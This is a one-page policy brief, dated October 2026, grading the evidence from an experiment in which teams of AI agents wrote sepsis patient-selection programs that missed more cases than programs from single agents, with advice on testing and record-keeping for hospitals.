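Most officials will not read the studies themselves. This brief, dated 7 October 2026, covers the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues. The certainty rating uses the GRADE scale.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a team of AI agents writes a program that selects hospital patients for sepsis treatment, the program misses more patients than one written by a single agent. |
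| Comparator | One agent with the same job. Nobody tested the team's agents kept apart, so dividing up the work may be the cause, rather than contact between agents. |
| Effect | Teams' programs caught between 1 and 59 percentage points fewer cases, depending on the model. Chance could explain the two smallest gaps (1 and 5 points). |
| Certainty | Low. The researchers counted missed patients objectively, but in one simulated task with an unrealistically small budget. Results varied widely between models. |
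| Models covered | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. No other developer's models. |
| Advice | Before a hospital uses such a program, require a test on past patient records and set a minimum share of cases it must catch, whoever wrote it. Have suppliers record whether a team wrote it. Do not ban messages between agents: a group chat nearly closed the gap for Mythos Preview. |
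| Cost if the claim is false | One test per program, which would also catch faulty programs written by single agents or people. |
| Expiry date | 7 January 2027, or when the supplier changes its model, if that is sooner. |
| What would make the advice stricter | Programs written by teams pass the test but miss more patients than others in a staged trial. Hospitals should then stop using them for this purpose. |
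| What would relax it | With a realistic budget and current models from at least two developers, the 95% interval for the gap lies entirely below 5 points. Suppliers could then stop recording who wrote the program, but the test should stay. |
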